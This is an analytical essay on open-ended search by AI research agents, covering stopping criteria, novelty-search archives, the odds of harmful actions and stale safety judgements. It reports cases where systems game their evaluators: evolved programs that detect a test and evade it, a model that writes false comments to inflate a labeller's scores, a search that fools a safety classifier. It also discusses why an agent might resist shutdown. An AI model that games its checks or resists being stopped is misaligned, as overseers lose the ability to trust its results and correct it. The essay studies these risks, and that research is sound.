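Small budgets may also matter. *FML-bench* allowed 100 experiments per run, and each experiment in *rTaste* had at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor. Under such limits, a new method that needs several rounds of adjustment will look worse than a recipe that has already been tuned. The autumn's mathematical work included a much larger effort. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026). Credit for the method is in dispute.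 The cost of a run did not predict success in *FML-bench*, but that comparison covered only runs of 100 experiments, so it does not show what would happen with a budget a thousand times larger.

More time helps only if the agent uses it to explore. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a long run in which an agent kept to directions that had recently worked and became more cautious after failures. It suggests using one in every few experiments to test a mechanism the agent has never tried, however unlikely it seems to succeed. This remedy is untested. *Iteris* (2026), a system for open problems in computational mathematics, uses a separate agent to try side ideas and warn when the main plan has become too narrow.

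Raters can make originality look rarer or more common than it is. The top category of a rating scale may also describe something that is rare in human research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) rates ideas from 0 to 100 and reserves scores above 80 for new mechanisms, noting "Rare, and that is expected." To judge how bad the count of zero in *Heuresis* is, we would therefore need to know how many ordinary human papers the same rater would label "Original."

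Judgements of novelty also depend on how the question is asked. In *rTaste*, about a fifth of the non-obvious experiments that went beyond a paper also appeared on a list of obvious follow-ups. The timing of the judgement matters too. *rTaste* recounts work by Si and colleagues in which experts first rated language models' ideas as more novel than human ones, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers had carried the ideas out. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), likewise finds that generated ideas often become weaker after implementation. But strict raters probably don't explain the whole shortage. *Heuresis* also found that the more novel ideas performed worse, and Tang and Yang measured the narrow range of ideas by the distances between them, without asking anyone to rate originality.

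Choosing a problem seems to be a separate difficulty. Fujimura concludes that autonomous research agents most need to improve at forming questions that matter. The evidence comes from only five papers, and nobody compared the AI reviewers' low novelty ratings with human decisions. On a larger scale, Tang and Yang found that agents change methods much more often than questions, which supports Fujimura's conclusion.

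Yet agents can struggle even when people supply a good question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents made some minor findings that interested the papers' authors, but they did not substantively answer the questions. Their hypotheses resembled the authors' early approaches, and they settled on unpromising hypotheses too soon. Their instructions required them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. They had no proof checker or score for detecting a failing approach, so they had to judge for themselves when to abandon one.

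## Why does an open-ended search have no natural stopping point?

Sheth and colleagues warn that an open-ended search may continue without limit. Dropping a poor approach too late wastes part of a run, but deciding when to end the whole run is a separate problem. A natural stopping point follows from the goal of the search. AutoDiscovery's limit of 500 hypotheses does not qualify because it ends the search whether or not anything is left to find.

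### How success changes the objective

Suppose somebody asks a research agent to raise a language model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 60 to 90 per cent. The agent can check the score after every experiment and stop the first time it reaches 90. It may never get there, but the objective defines what counts as finished.

Now suppose the request is for the highest possible accuracy. No result below 100 per cent proves that a better one doesn't exist, but the agent's progress still helps in deciding when to stop. Accuracy can't pass 100 per cent, so there is room for at most 40 improvements of a full percentage point. If the best score hasn't moved for a week, that is a reason to stop, though the search may only be stuck in a dead end like those in the maze experiment.

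When an agent is asked for research directions unlike any found so far, each find changes what it is looking for. The find lowers the novelty scores of similar directions, so the agent then does better to search elsewhere. But it brings the search no closer to completion, because no total amount of novelty counts as enough. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008), which introduced novelty search, describes the method as having "no objective other than continually finding novel behaviors".

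A round that finds little new doesn't end the search either, because the algorithm takes the candidates with the highest novelty scores as parents, however low those scores are. The search may even get better at reaching new behaviours. According to *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, rewarding novelty favours candidates that are very mobile in the space of behaviours, even when that space has limits.

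The definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues rules out a last artifact, because its novelty condition requires every artifact to be followed by one that is harder to predict. But the condition doesn't specify how much harder. If the observer's expected losses were 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each would exceed the one before, but none would reach 2. The search would always count as novel, even as the added surprise shrank toward zero.

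The observer may also reach a limit before the search does. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles. Once the reader's memory is full, they start to forget earlier articles, so a longer history no longer makes the next one easier to understand. The sequence is then no longer learnable for that reader, even though new articles keep coming. An AI with a larger memory might still judge its own work open-ended after people can no longer follow it.

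A novelty objective doesn't indicate when a search is finished. Whether there is always something left to find depends on the descriptor.

### How soon a bounded space fills up

When Lehman and Stanley argued that novelty search doesn't have to try every possible network, they relied on domains such as mazes, which allow only a limited number of behaviours. In such domains, one can estimate when the archive will be full.

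Let the descriptor be a point in a square with sides of length 1, and let a find enter the archive only if it lies at least 0.1 from every earlier entry. Draw a disc of radius 0.05 around each entry. No two discs overlap, and all of them fit in a square with sides of 1.1, because a disc at the edge sticks out by 0.05. The number of entries is therefore at most

1.1² / (π × 0.05²) = 1.21 / 0.00785 ≈ 154.

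The archive may fill up sooner. Each entry keeps later finds out of a disc of radius 0.1 around it, so the archive is full once these discs cover the whole square. That takes at least 1/(π × 0.1²) discs, which rounds up to 32. The archive therefore fills up after between 32 and 154 entries.

Both calculations also work with more features, using balls instead of discs. The last column of the table shows the time needed to reach the lower bound if every experiment produced a new entry and took 75 seconds, AutoDiscovery's average.

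| Features in the descriptor | Entries needed to fill the space, at least | Entries that fit, at most | Time to reach the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 154 | 40 minutes |
| 3 | 239 | 2,542 | 5 hours |
| 5 | about 19,000 | about 979,000 | about 16 days |
| 10 | about 3.9 billion | about 10 trillion (10¹³) | about 9,300 years |

A search over ten features is finite, but no single agent will finish it. Ten thousand agents, as many as worked on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, would need between about one year and about 2,500 years.

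A full archive does not by itself stop the program. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018), which uses novelty search to explore what unusual computing hardware can do, observes that the population meanders around known behaviours until something passes the threshold. Many versions of the algorithm also move the threshold. *General Subpopulation Framework and Taming the Conflict Inside Populations* (2019) gives the usual rule, which multiplies the threshold by a number above 1 if too many candidates enter the archive and by a number below 1 if a set number fail to enter. If each reduction is 5 per cent, fourteen reductions more than halve the threshold, and at 0.05 the square has room for up to 561 entries instead of 154. The search can then continue until it reaches the limits of the computer's arithmetic, but it will be collecting differences that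 nobody cares about.

Forgetting has a similar effect, because the cycling that *BR-NS* describes can keep a search with a small archive running forever, even in a small space.

A designer can also have a search stop when it runs out of novelty. The program in *Particle Swarm Optimization based on Novelty Search* (2022) moves a swarm of candidate solutions through a space and measures how much of each one's surroundings is still unsearched. It stops the novelty search when all the leading candidates score "Low Novel", which works because the space is bounded.

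An unbounded space has no such limit. In the open maze, the robot could always stop a little further out. Research directions written in ordinary language are also unbounded, because an agent can always propose another one, such as testing arithmetic on longer numbers. Whether a search has an end can therefore depend on how its designer describes the same directions. A grid of topics and methods has a fixed number of cells, but a language model that compares written descriptions can keep accepting new ones.

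### What happened in actual runs

*Enhanced POET* (2020) compares the original POET with a version that can create a much wider range of obstacle courses. It measures progress by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far and that some agent eventually solved. In the original, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations because the program could create only a few types of obstacle, such as stumps and gaps. In the new version, the count was still rising at 60,000 iterations, after about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

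Progress in the new version slowed a little after 30,000 iterations. The paper attributes this to harder courses, which took the agents longer to learn, rather than to a shortage of new ones. The count alone could not distinguish between these explanations. The paper expects that even this world will eventually run out of courses that the simulated body can cross, but it attributes that limit to the world and calls the algorithm "arguably unbounded".

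*Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (Norstein, Ellefsen and Glette, 2023) compared bounded and unbounded descriptors. Both versions used a map of 25 × 25 cells, each of which could hold one terrain and a simulated creature that moved across it. The bounded version sorted terrains by maximum height and average steepness. The unbounded version sorted them by the complexity of the network that generated the terrain and by the error a second network, an autoencoder, made when reconstructing it from a compressed form. A large error suggested that the autoencoder had seen few similar terrains.

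Every 100 iterations, the program retrained the autoencoder on the terrains in the map. Terrains that had been unusual no longer counted as unusual, and some that had occupied separate cells now belonged in the same one. The share of filled cells therefore dropped slightly after each retraining, which left cells open for new terrains.

Norstein and colleagues ran each version 29 times for 16 hours, averaging 682,000 evaluations per run. The bounded version explored many more terrains, but the two solved about the same number. Part of this comparison used a map with almost the same axes as the bounded version, which gave that version an advantage. They expect the bounded version to stagnate once every cell holds a pair that is hard to beat. The autoencoder version could in theory continue for longer, if the autoencoder can remember all the terrains and still recognise new ones. The runs were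 too short to test either prediction.

Their results also show a problem with stopping when the map is full. Some cells required a terrain with great height but little average steepness. Only a tall wall right after the start could produce such a terrain, and no creature got past it. An empty cell accepted only creatures that covered more than 100 units of ground, so these cells would have stayed empty, and a program that waited for a full map would never have stopped, even though the map was bounded.

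*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) provides more recent evidence from a search over text. The system recommends items from a fixed list, and a language model writes a reason for each recommendation. In one task, it searched 6,332 American companies for ones that Walt Disney might buy. A second model judges whether each recommendation is new compared with its three nearest neighbours in the archive. New recommendations are added to the archive, while any other must beat its nearest neighbour to replace it.

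Each run lasted 1,000 evaluations. Semantic diversity, the average distance in meaning between archive entries, changed little after about the first 100, but the archive kept growing. With the stronger of two language models writing the reasons, it reached an average of 214 recommendations for Disney and 730 in a task that recommended papers to an open-endedness researcher. Ishida and colleagues think this happened because the judge compared each recommendation only with its neighbours, so it could admit distinct ideas from within the region the archive already spanned.

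Diversity, measured as the average distance between items, levelled off after 100 evaluations, but the archive was still growing at 1,000. Neither measure reliably shows when to stop. Points scattered evenly over a square with sides of 1 lie about 0.52 apart on average, whether there are 50 of them or 5,000, so the search can keep finding things within a region after the average levels off. Archive size depends on how readily a language model classifies something as new. The archive's average quality kept rising in every task except the one where quality came from readers' fixed ratings of books, which is better evidence for continuing.

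Ishida and colleagues call the search open-ended because each item allows unlimited reasons, although the list of items is finite. But none of the full system's final archives contained the same item twice, so the growth came from new items rather than new reasons for old ones. In the book task, the program couldn't pick the same book twice, and one reader's list had only about 1,100 books, so that search would have run out soon after its 1,000 evaluations.

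### Does maximising ever finish?

A defender of open-ended search could object that goals other than novelty also lack a natural stopping point. An agent that has to make as much money as possible, or prove as many theorems as possible, never finishes either.

The philosopher John Pollock (1983) described a pure case of this problem in *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?* An immortal person owns a bottle of wine that keeps getting better. Every day it is better to wait than to drink, so an owner who always takes the better option never drinks the wine, which is the worst outcome. Since no day is the best one, the owner has to settle for a day that is good enough.

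Satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s, means setting a level of aspiration and taking the first option that reaches it. Michael Slote (1984) argued in *Satisficing Consequentialism* that an agent may settle for good enough even when something better is freely available. Philip Pettit, replying under the same title, saw no good reason to turn down the better option in that case. Satisficing is much easier to defend when searching an unbounded space, because another find is always possible and there is no best moment to stop.

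A search would have an end if someone asked it for ten research directions that each score at least 7 out of 10. That request is close to what Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, calls a task, a goal that an AI can meet about as well as possible with limited time and effort in a limited part of the world. "Keep finding new directions" is not a task. But the required score is hard to choose, because no one knows in advance how good the undiscovered directions are. Simon's satisficers adjust their aspirations as they learn how easy good options are to find, and the moving threshold in novelty search does something similar. But that threshold controls what enters the archive, not when the search ends, so lowering it keeps the search going, whereas satisficers who lower their aspirations can stop sooner.

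Even a fixed threshold may not stop a search. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. If it tries to maximise the probability of having reached the goal, it can keep recounting the paperclips, because it can never be completely certain. A program that checks a score once and exits doesn't have this problem. A threshold therefore stops the search only if the agent accepts ordinary evidence of having met it.

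The objection is right in principle, but the practical difference is large. An accuracy score is like a descriptor with a single feature. On a line from 0 to 1, at most 11 entries can lie at least 0.1 apart, so a search that must beat its best score by 0.1 each time can improve at most ten times. With ten features and the same minimum distance, the limit is about 10 trillion entries. An agent that maximises accuracy will probably plateau within its budget, but one that collects novelty may never do so, and the people in charge of it then lose a useful signal.

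People also deliberately omit a stopping point from some searches with a fixed objective. Autoresearch, a greedy search program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has an agent edit a training script and test each change for five minutes. A set of notes on the program, *karpathy/autoresearch*, lists "Never stop" among the agent's instructions. An analyst cited in Fortune (2026) says the instructions include a criterion for when to stop and report. The two accounts conflict, unless the analyst meant the time limit on each experiment.

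### An endless loop and a wish to continue

A search can go on because its program has no end condition, which a limit on the number of steps solves. It can also go on because an agent acts to keep it going, which is a different problem.

QD-Rec repeats its steps for T rounds. Changing T from 1,000 to 10 ends the search after ten rounds, and the algorithm has no mechanism to prevent this. The novelty check compares a recommendation with entries already in the archive, and the quality score rates only the recommendation. Neither takes later rounds into account, so a recommendation can't score higher by making the search last longer. The same is true of basic novelty search and basic MAP-Elites.

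By contrast, an agent wants to continue, in the sense that matters for safety, if it chooses actions for their future effects and would lose something it values by stopping. Suppose an agent values each find at 1 and expects to make one an hour. If it were switched off 100 hours early, it would expect to lose 100 in value, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown if doing so would lose it less than that. Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that agents with very different goals would have such reasons to protect themselves.

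An agent can have a reason to resist being switched off even if its goal has a clear end. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if somebody switches it off on the way. QD-Rec has no built-in stopping point, but it has no reason to resist being stopped. Where an agent does have such a reason, an open-ended goal makes it last longer. The robot has little reason to resist once it has delivered the coffee, while an agent that values every new find always has a reason to continue.

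Research agents built on language models are harder to classify. An instruction never to stop is only a sentence in the model's context, but the model may follow it in ways its author did not intend. A counter outside the agent still ends the run if the agent can't change the counter. Lenat had to protect part of EURISKO's code for a similar reason.

### How people end research projects

Human science as a whole has no end condition either, but its projects do end, often for reasons that have little to do with the question under study. A grant runs out, or a doctoral student has to submit a thesis. In November 2000 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shut down its LEP collider. Some physicists had seen possible signs of the Higgs boson and wanted another year of data to settle the question, but CERN's management judged that the money and the tunnel would be more useful for the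 next project, the more powerful Large Hadron Collider. That machine found the particle in 2012, at a mass beyond LEP's reach.

In *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research* (1879), the philosopher Charles Peirce worked out a theory of when to move from one research problem to another. More work on the same problem tends to bring smaller and smaller gains, so a researcher with limited money should move on when the next expense would achieve more elsewhere. This gives a reason to stop before the first problem is exhausted, and it applies to an open-ended search as well. But it depends on money being scarce, and a run in the experiments by Ishida and colleagues cost only about $13 to $62. At that price, researchers may be able to pay for the next run without giving up anything else.

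Agents can partly decide for themselves when to stop. Fujimura's agents could submit their papers before the deadline, but by then each had settled on one question, and writing a paper about it is a limited task. Taking up another question was a separate decision, which Fujimura made by starting another run.

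## Why would open-ended search produce more unanticipated actions?

A longer search gives an agent more time to do something its designers did not foresee. Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that open-endedness itself makes a system harder to predict. If they are right, research agents would take more unanticipated actions per hour in open-ended search than when working on a problem they were given.

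The argument concerns artifacts, such as papers and programs, whereas an unanticipated action is something an agent does while producing one. An agent may find a surprising pattern in a table of mutations using its usual statistical tests, or may delete somebody's files to free up disk space while producing a dull result. The claim that open-ended search would produce more unanticipated actions therefore depends on how new findings lead to new actions.

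### New problems require new tools

Open-ended search leads to unanticipated actions most directly by letting the agent choose the problem. A person who asks an agent to improve a small language model's arithmetic can list roughly what the work requires: the model, some exercises and a few hours on a graphics processor. They can allow these and refuse everything else. If the agent picks the problem, they have to set its permissions before anyone knows what the work will be. The agent may need satellite images and mapping software one week, and hospital statistics the next.

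Suppose an agent could take up any of 20 problems, and each requires three tools that the others don't. An administrator who doesn't know which problem the agent will choose has to allow all 60 tools instead of just three, 57 of which the agent won't need. Tools can also have unexpected effects in combination. Three tools form only 3 pairs, which somebody could check one by one, but 60 tools form 1,770.

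How much open-ended search adds to unanticipated actions depends on the system. AutoDiscovery chooses every hypothesis but tests them all by writing code to analyse the same uploaded data, so its questions vary much more than its actions. Fujimura's agents look for public data on almost any societal problem, which makes their actions harder to foresee. But broad permissions can also make actions harder to foresee when an agent has a fixed objective, such as a coding assistant with full access to a computer.

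### Novelty scores and archives

A novelty score is highest for candidates that resemble few entries in the archive. If reviewers have learned what to expect by reading the archive, the search favours the candidates they have the least experience with. A search with a fixed objective does not favour unfamiliar candidates, although it may also find them.

Whether the search encourages new actions depends on what the descriptor records. If it records only topic and method, an agent gets credit for studying a new topic but not for using the file system in a new way. If it recorded the commands the agent ran, an unfamiliar command, such as one that changes who can read a file, would raise the score even when the experiment didn't need it.

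Archives also let small changes add up when stored solutions become parents, as in MAP-Elites. Suppose a reviewer approves any program that differs from its parent in at most 5 per cent of its lines. If each step changes a random 5 per cent of the lines, about 36 per cent of the original lines remain after 20 approved steps and about 5 per cent after 60, yet the reviewer may never have compared the latest program with the first.

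Basic novelty search builds on its archive less directly. Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues (2021) point out in *Selection-Expansion* that it uses the archive only to calculate novelty, and loses any candidate it does not select for the next population. Searches with a fixed objective can also build on old results, as AIM does. So this mechanism is not specific to open-ended search, though an archive that keeps weak but unusual finds offers a wider range of starting points.

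### Does novelty search eventually go everywhere?

If a search covers everything an agent can do, it will also reach any harmful actions the agent can take. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, argue that novelty search comes close to such coverage. In the long run, they say, it behaves like uniform random search over the descriptor space, so regions of equal size are equally likely to contain the next candidate. Their model of this process was consistent with one classic experiment.

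Open-ended search may produce more unanticipated actions because it keeps moving towards sparse regions of descriptor space until the density evens out. This is useful because the algorithm cannot pick a point in that space directly. In the maze, for example, it can change a robot's neural network but cannot directly set where the robot finishes.

*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* adds evidence from three simulations, including the hard maze and a robot arm that pushes a ball. For the maze and the arm, the researchers divided the possible outcomes into 2,500 cells. They measured how many cells could be reached by altered copies of the current population, and how evenly the copies covered them. Novelty search did better on both measures than selecting for a goal or at random. Its population also kept moving after it reached the boundaries, returning to old areas that had become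 relatively sparse. When the researchers restarted the population and froze the record used to calculate novelty, coverage stayed low.

The theoretical result depends on several conditions. *BR-NS* states that the descriptor space must be bounded, and no uniform distribution exists on an unbounded plane. The descriptor also has to represent behaviour well. Because the result describes the long run, it does not predict where the first few hundred candidates will fall.

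### The chance of reaching something harmful

Suppose that a fraction q of the reachable behaviour is harmful, that a search samples this behaviour uniformly and that its trials are independent. The probability of at least one harmful trial in n is then

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Trials | If 0.1 per cent is harmful | If 0.01 per cent is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| 500 | 39 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
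| 3,000 | 95 per cent | 26 per cent |

A short test can therefore be misleading. If 0.1 per cent of actions are harmful, a test of 100 actions will usually find none, but a run of 3,000 will almost certainly include at least one. The 0.1 per cent figure is illustrative, because nobody has measured how often a research agent's actions are harmful.

That share also depends on the descriptor. Suppose an agent can write between 1 megabyte and 1 terabyte of data to a shared disk, and anything above 100 gigabytes disrupts other users. About 90 per cent of the range is harmful on a linear scale, but only a sixth is harmful on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same space. A search that samples evenly on one scale therefore samples very unevenly on the other.

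In practice, searches often fail to cover the space evenly. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, tested novelty search on a spiral, where neighbouring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. Without an archive, the search covered the whole spiral only when it measured distance along the curve and its random changes did not favour the outer turns. A large archive could offset these biases by making the outer turns less novel, which sent the search back towards the centre. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries were too small, and reliable success required more than 1,000.

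Coverage also becomes harder with more features. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, grew archives by altering random entries and keeping the results that were far enough from all the others. They then imagined a ball around each entry and estimated how much of a test region the balls filled. The balls filled about 43 per cent with two features, 21 per cent with three and only 0.5 per cent with six. The best possible arrangement with six features would fill 37 per cent. Novelty search can also perform poorly because of vast spaces and irrelevant features, so *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) added a performance objective to it.

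In an unbounded space, a search may stop expanding while still running. In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand (2020) studied a simple form of novelty search in an unbounded five-dimensional space. The archive kept growing, but new entries eventually mostly filled gaps in the region it already covered. This happened within 500 generations in all seven versions with a separate population. Wiegand measured distances between solutions rather than between their behaviours, so the result may not carry over exactly to other searches. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) also reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains.

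The trials are also not independent, because new candidates usually come from old ones. This can lower the risk. Suppose each group of ten trials consists of near copies that behave the same way. Then 3,000 trials provide only 300 independent chances, and the probability of reaching the harmful 0.1 per cent falls from 95 to 26 per cent. But if the search reaches it, the agent will probably take the harmful action ten times.

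Keeping a record of past attempts can also raise the risk. If one of 1,000 equally likely kinds of behaviour is harmful, 1,000 independent trials have a 63 per cent chance of finding it, while a search that never repeats a behaviour is certain to find it in that many attempts. Bowman and Grindrod expect archive-based methods to do better than uniform random search in some respects, since they can use earlier finds to decide where to look.

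Research agents built on language models are even further from the theory. Novelty search makes small random changes and assumes that similar candidates behave similarly. Chenu and colleagues say this assumption usually fails even for neural networks that control robots. A language model writes whole proposals instead of making small changes, and its habits influence what it proposes. Tang and Yang found that AI ideas were more similar to one another than human papers were, and the agent considered the same satellite dataset in all five of Fujimura's final runs. These habits leave much of the space unexplored but make the agents easier to predict than a uniform search.

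The number of trials also matters for searches with a fixed objective. Sheth and colleagues mention FunSearch, a program that evolves code and scores solutions in a fixed way. It needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. A long search of this kind may have more opportunities to go wrong than an open-ended search that ends after 500 hypotheses.

### Three levels of incentives

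Even when the designers of a search know what they want, they may have little control over what it produces. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain this with three levels of incentives:

- The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes to achieve, normally without causing harm.
- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually rewards.
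- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if the search produces agents that can learn.

When a search has a fixed objective, the explicit incentives are often close to the ideal objective. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentives are more of a guess about which conditions will lead to good results. A laboratory may want important discoveries but reward how different they are from earlier ones. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to an economic regulator or a research funder, who sets the conditions for other people's work without specifying its results.

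Their main example is biological evolution. They treat it as if its ideal objective had been to create beneficial intelligence, although its explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce. Humans in turn have incentives, such as hunger, that helped their ancestors survive. But in rich countries, more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. People also use birth control, which lets them satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

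Ecoffet and colleagues see potential benefits in this divergence as well as risks. They argue that much of what people value, including justice and creativity, exists because humans can pursue more than reproduction. Many safety researchers want an AI's incentives to match those its designers chose. An open-ended search may produce something better than its explicit incentives call for, and its designers may hope it does. But they can't count on this, because an agent that departs from its incentives could also develop worse ones.

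The three levels fit research agents only partly. AutoDiscovery's ideal objective might be findings that help oncologists, and its explicit incentive is a change in a language model's beliefs. But the search doesn't create the model, whose tendencies come from earlier training. Agent incentives become more relevant when an agent can rewrite its own instructions or train a successor. EURISKO's search created new heuristics, and one of them gained a high rating by getting itself credited with other heuristics' discoveries.

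It is uncertain how far people can steer such a process. Ecoffet and colleagues note that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can shape what evolution has already produced. However, the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the original problem unsolved.

### When a safety judgement goes out of date

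Reviewers usually base safety checks on past cases. A filter that catches 99 per cent of harmful experiments in a test may catch far fewer in an unfamiliar field. Any long project can move away from the test cases, but a novelty score rewards doing so.

Sheth and colleagues describe this problem formally. Let Mₜ be what an observer knows after seeing the first t artifacts, and let h(A) be the harm that artifact A causes. The estimated risk is the expected harm given this knowledge:

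Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ].

The observer accepts an artifact as safe if its estimated risk is no more than a threshold, ε. The safety judgement fails over time if there are two future artifacts, A′ and a later A*, such that

Rₜ(A′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(A*) > ε.

For example, suppose we measure harm as damage in dollars and set ε to $100. An agent's first 50 experiments train small models on public data, and each has an expected damage of $5. The 51st looks for security flaws in network software and has an expected damage of $2,000, so approving the first 50 is no reason to approve it.

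Sheth and colleagues conclude that safety must cover the whole series of artifacts, not only those that existed at deployment. This is sensible, but their formula defines the failure without proving that open-ended systems must fail this way. A system that composes ever more surprising chess problems could meet the novelty condition forever without causing any harm. For a parallel condition about alignment with human values, they acknowledge that the failure is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone".

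The formula also uses the observer's knowledge at time t for both artifacts, so the observer in the example could already have recognised the network experiment as dangerous. The most worrying case is an artifact that looks safe at time t but turns out to be harmful. It would satisfy Rₜ(A) ≤ ε, so the formula would not count it as a failure.

### Unpredictable artifacts can be harmless

Something can be hard to predict in detail but easy to predict in the respect that matters. Nobody can reliably predict the exact sequence of 100 fair coin tosses, but the number of heads will be between 35 and 65 about 99.8 per cent of the time. Similarly, a reviewer may be unable to predict what an agent will discover but be confident that it will run statistical tests on a laptop. The novelty condition makes artifacts harder to predict under the observer's chosen measure of error, and that measure may have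 nothing to do with harm.

Under the learnability condition, an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given future artifact. This partly answers the claim that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, but it doesn't guarantee that the observer can keep up with the system.

Two invented systems show why. Let ℓ(t, T) again be the average error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. In system A the error is 1 + T − t, and in system B it is T − t/2. Both systems satisfy novelty, because the error grows with T, and learnability, because the error falls as t grows.

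| Artifact to predict | System A, observer has seen none | System A, observer has seen all earlier ones | System B, observer has seen none | System B, observer has seen all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 11 | 2 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 100th | 101 | 2 | 100 | 50.5 |

In system A, the attentive observer predicts each new artifact equally well. In system B, watching cuts the observer's prediction error roughly in half, but the artifacts still keep getting harder to predict. Both systems meet the definition of open-endedness, so reviewers can't use it to determine whether a system's artifacts will become harder for them to predict.

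Reviewers also have to learn the right things early enough. A reviewer who has read 200 papers by an agent may be good at predicting its next hypothesis but still not know which files it will delete. And learning to predict deletions after seeing the first one is too late if it destroyed the only copy of a dataset.

Unexpected behaviour can even be the purpose of a search. Researchers use open-ended methods to find inputs that make other AI systems fail, so that the weaknesses can be fixed before those systems go into use. Sheth and colleagues accept this as an important argument for such methods, but think the risks still need study.

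### Fixed objectives can lead straight to harm

Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with reinforcement learning on a fixed reward, where one can at least predict that high-reward behaviour is more likely than low-reward behaviour. But designers can know that a score will rise without knowing how the agent will raise it. In a hypothetical example from Ecoffet and colleagues, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the dirt it collects might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt over and over.

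A fixed objective can also make such an action common. Suppose a search evolves control programs for the robot, and 1 in 1,000 programs happens to puncture the bag. If these programs leave twice as many copies as the others in each generation, they make up about half the population after ten generations. In novelty search, the first program to puncture the bag would get a high score, but similar programs would soon score less. The search might return to this behaviour later, when the area around it was relatively sparse, but it would not keep selecting it.

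Open-ended search is more likely than search with a fixed objective to keep a harmful action that lowers the score. A search for the cleanest floor will tend to reject programs that drive the robot downstairs, because a broken robot collects no more dirt. Novelty search may keep such a program because no earlier robot has ended up at the bottom of the stairs. However, a fixed objective encourages harmful actions that raise the score.

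Many open-ended research agents face both problems, because they choose their own questions but use a fixed formula or model to judge the results. In AutoDiscovery, for example, a surprise caused by a coding error gets the same credit as a real discovery and draws the search further into that branch.

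## What unanticipated behaviour has been recorded, and did open-endedness cause it?

For a long time, researchers shared stories of unexpected machine behaviour mainly by word of mouth. They fixed the bug or changed the experiment, and left the behaviour out of the paper. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collected such stories from people who evolve programs and artificial organisms. A sequel by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, adds 26 cases from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented and told by the scientists involved. Both collections consist of cases chosen because they were surprising, so they can show that a kind of behaviour occurs but not how often.

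### Surprises from digital evolution

Some of the best-known cases come from searches with a fixed objective. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to walk fast and measured their speed by the horizontal movement of their centre of mass. Some creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and scored well by falling over instead of walking.

In 2001 Wilke and colleagues were studying how evolving programs cope with mutations, and wanted to exclude mutations that sped up replication. They tested each mutant in isolation and discarded it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway. Some programs had evolved to stop replicating whenever they received the inputs used in the test, so they passed it and then replicated quickly elsewhere. The test itself gave these programs an advantage, without any reward for novelty.

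MAP-Elites produced one surprising result partly because of its archive. In a 2015 experiment, it searched for ways a six-legged robot could walk and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The archive therefore had a cell for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground, and the search filled it with a gait in which the robot moved upside down. A search for the fastest gait would have kept this one only if it was the fastest.

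### Archives full of false finds

Dharna and colleagues describe two other MAP-Elites searches whose unexpected behaviour was less welcome. ACES, a system by Pourcel and colleagues, generates programming puzzles and sorts them by the combination of skills they require. One language model writes the puzzles and another labels the skills. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that falsely listed extra skills as required. The second model included these skills in its labels, so the archive appeared to fill with varied puzzles. Pourcel and colleagues solved the problem by showing the second model only the code.

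Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers can find its weaknesses. At first, it scored each prompt by a classifier's estimated probability that the answer was unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that the classifier rated safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled up with attacks that did not work. The team switched to a judge that compares answers instead of scoring them one at a time, which was harder to exploit.

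The reward for diversity contributed to the failure in ACES, because a false claim of variety helps only in a search that rewards variety. The failure in Rainbow Teaming could easily have happened without an archive, since any search that maximises a classifier's score may find inputs the classifier gets wrong. An earlier search, EURISKO, also exploited its own ratings when one of its heuristics was credited with other heuristics' discoveries.

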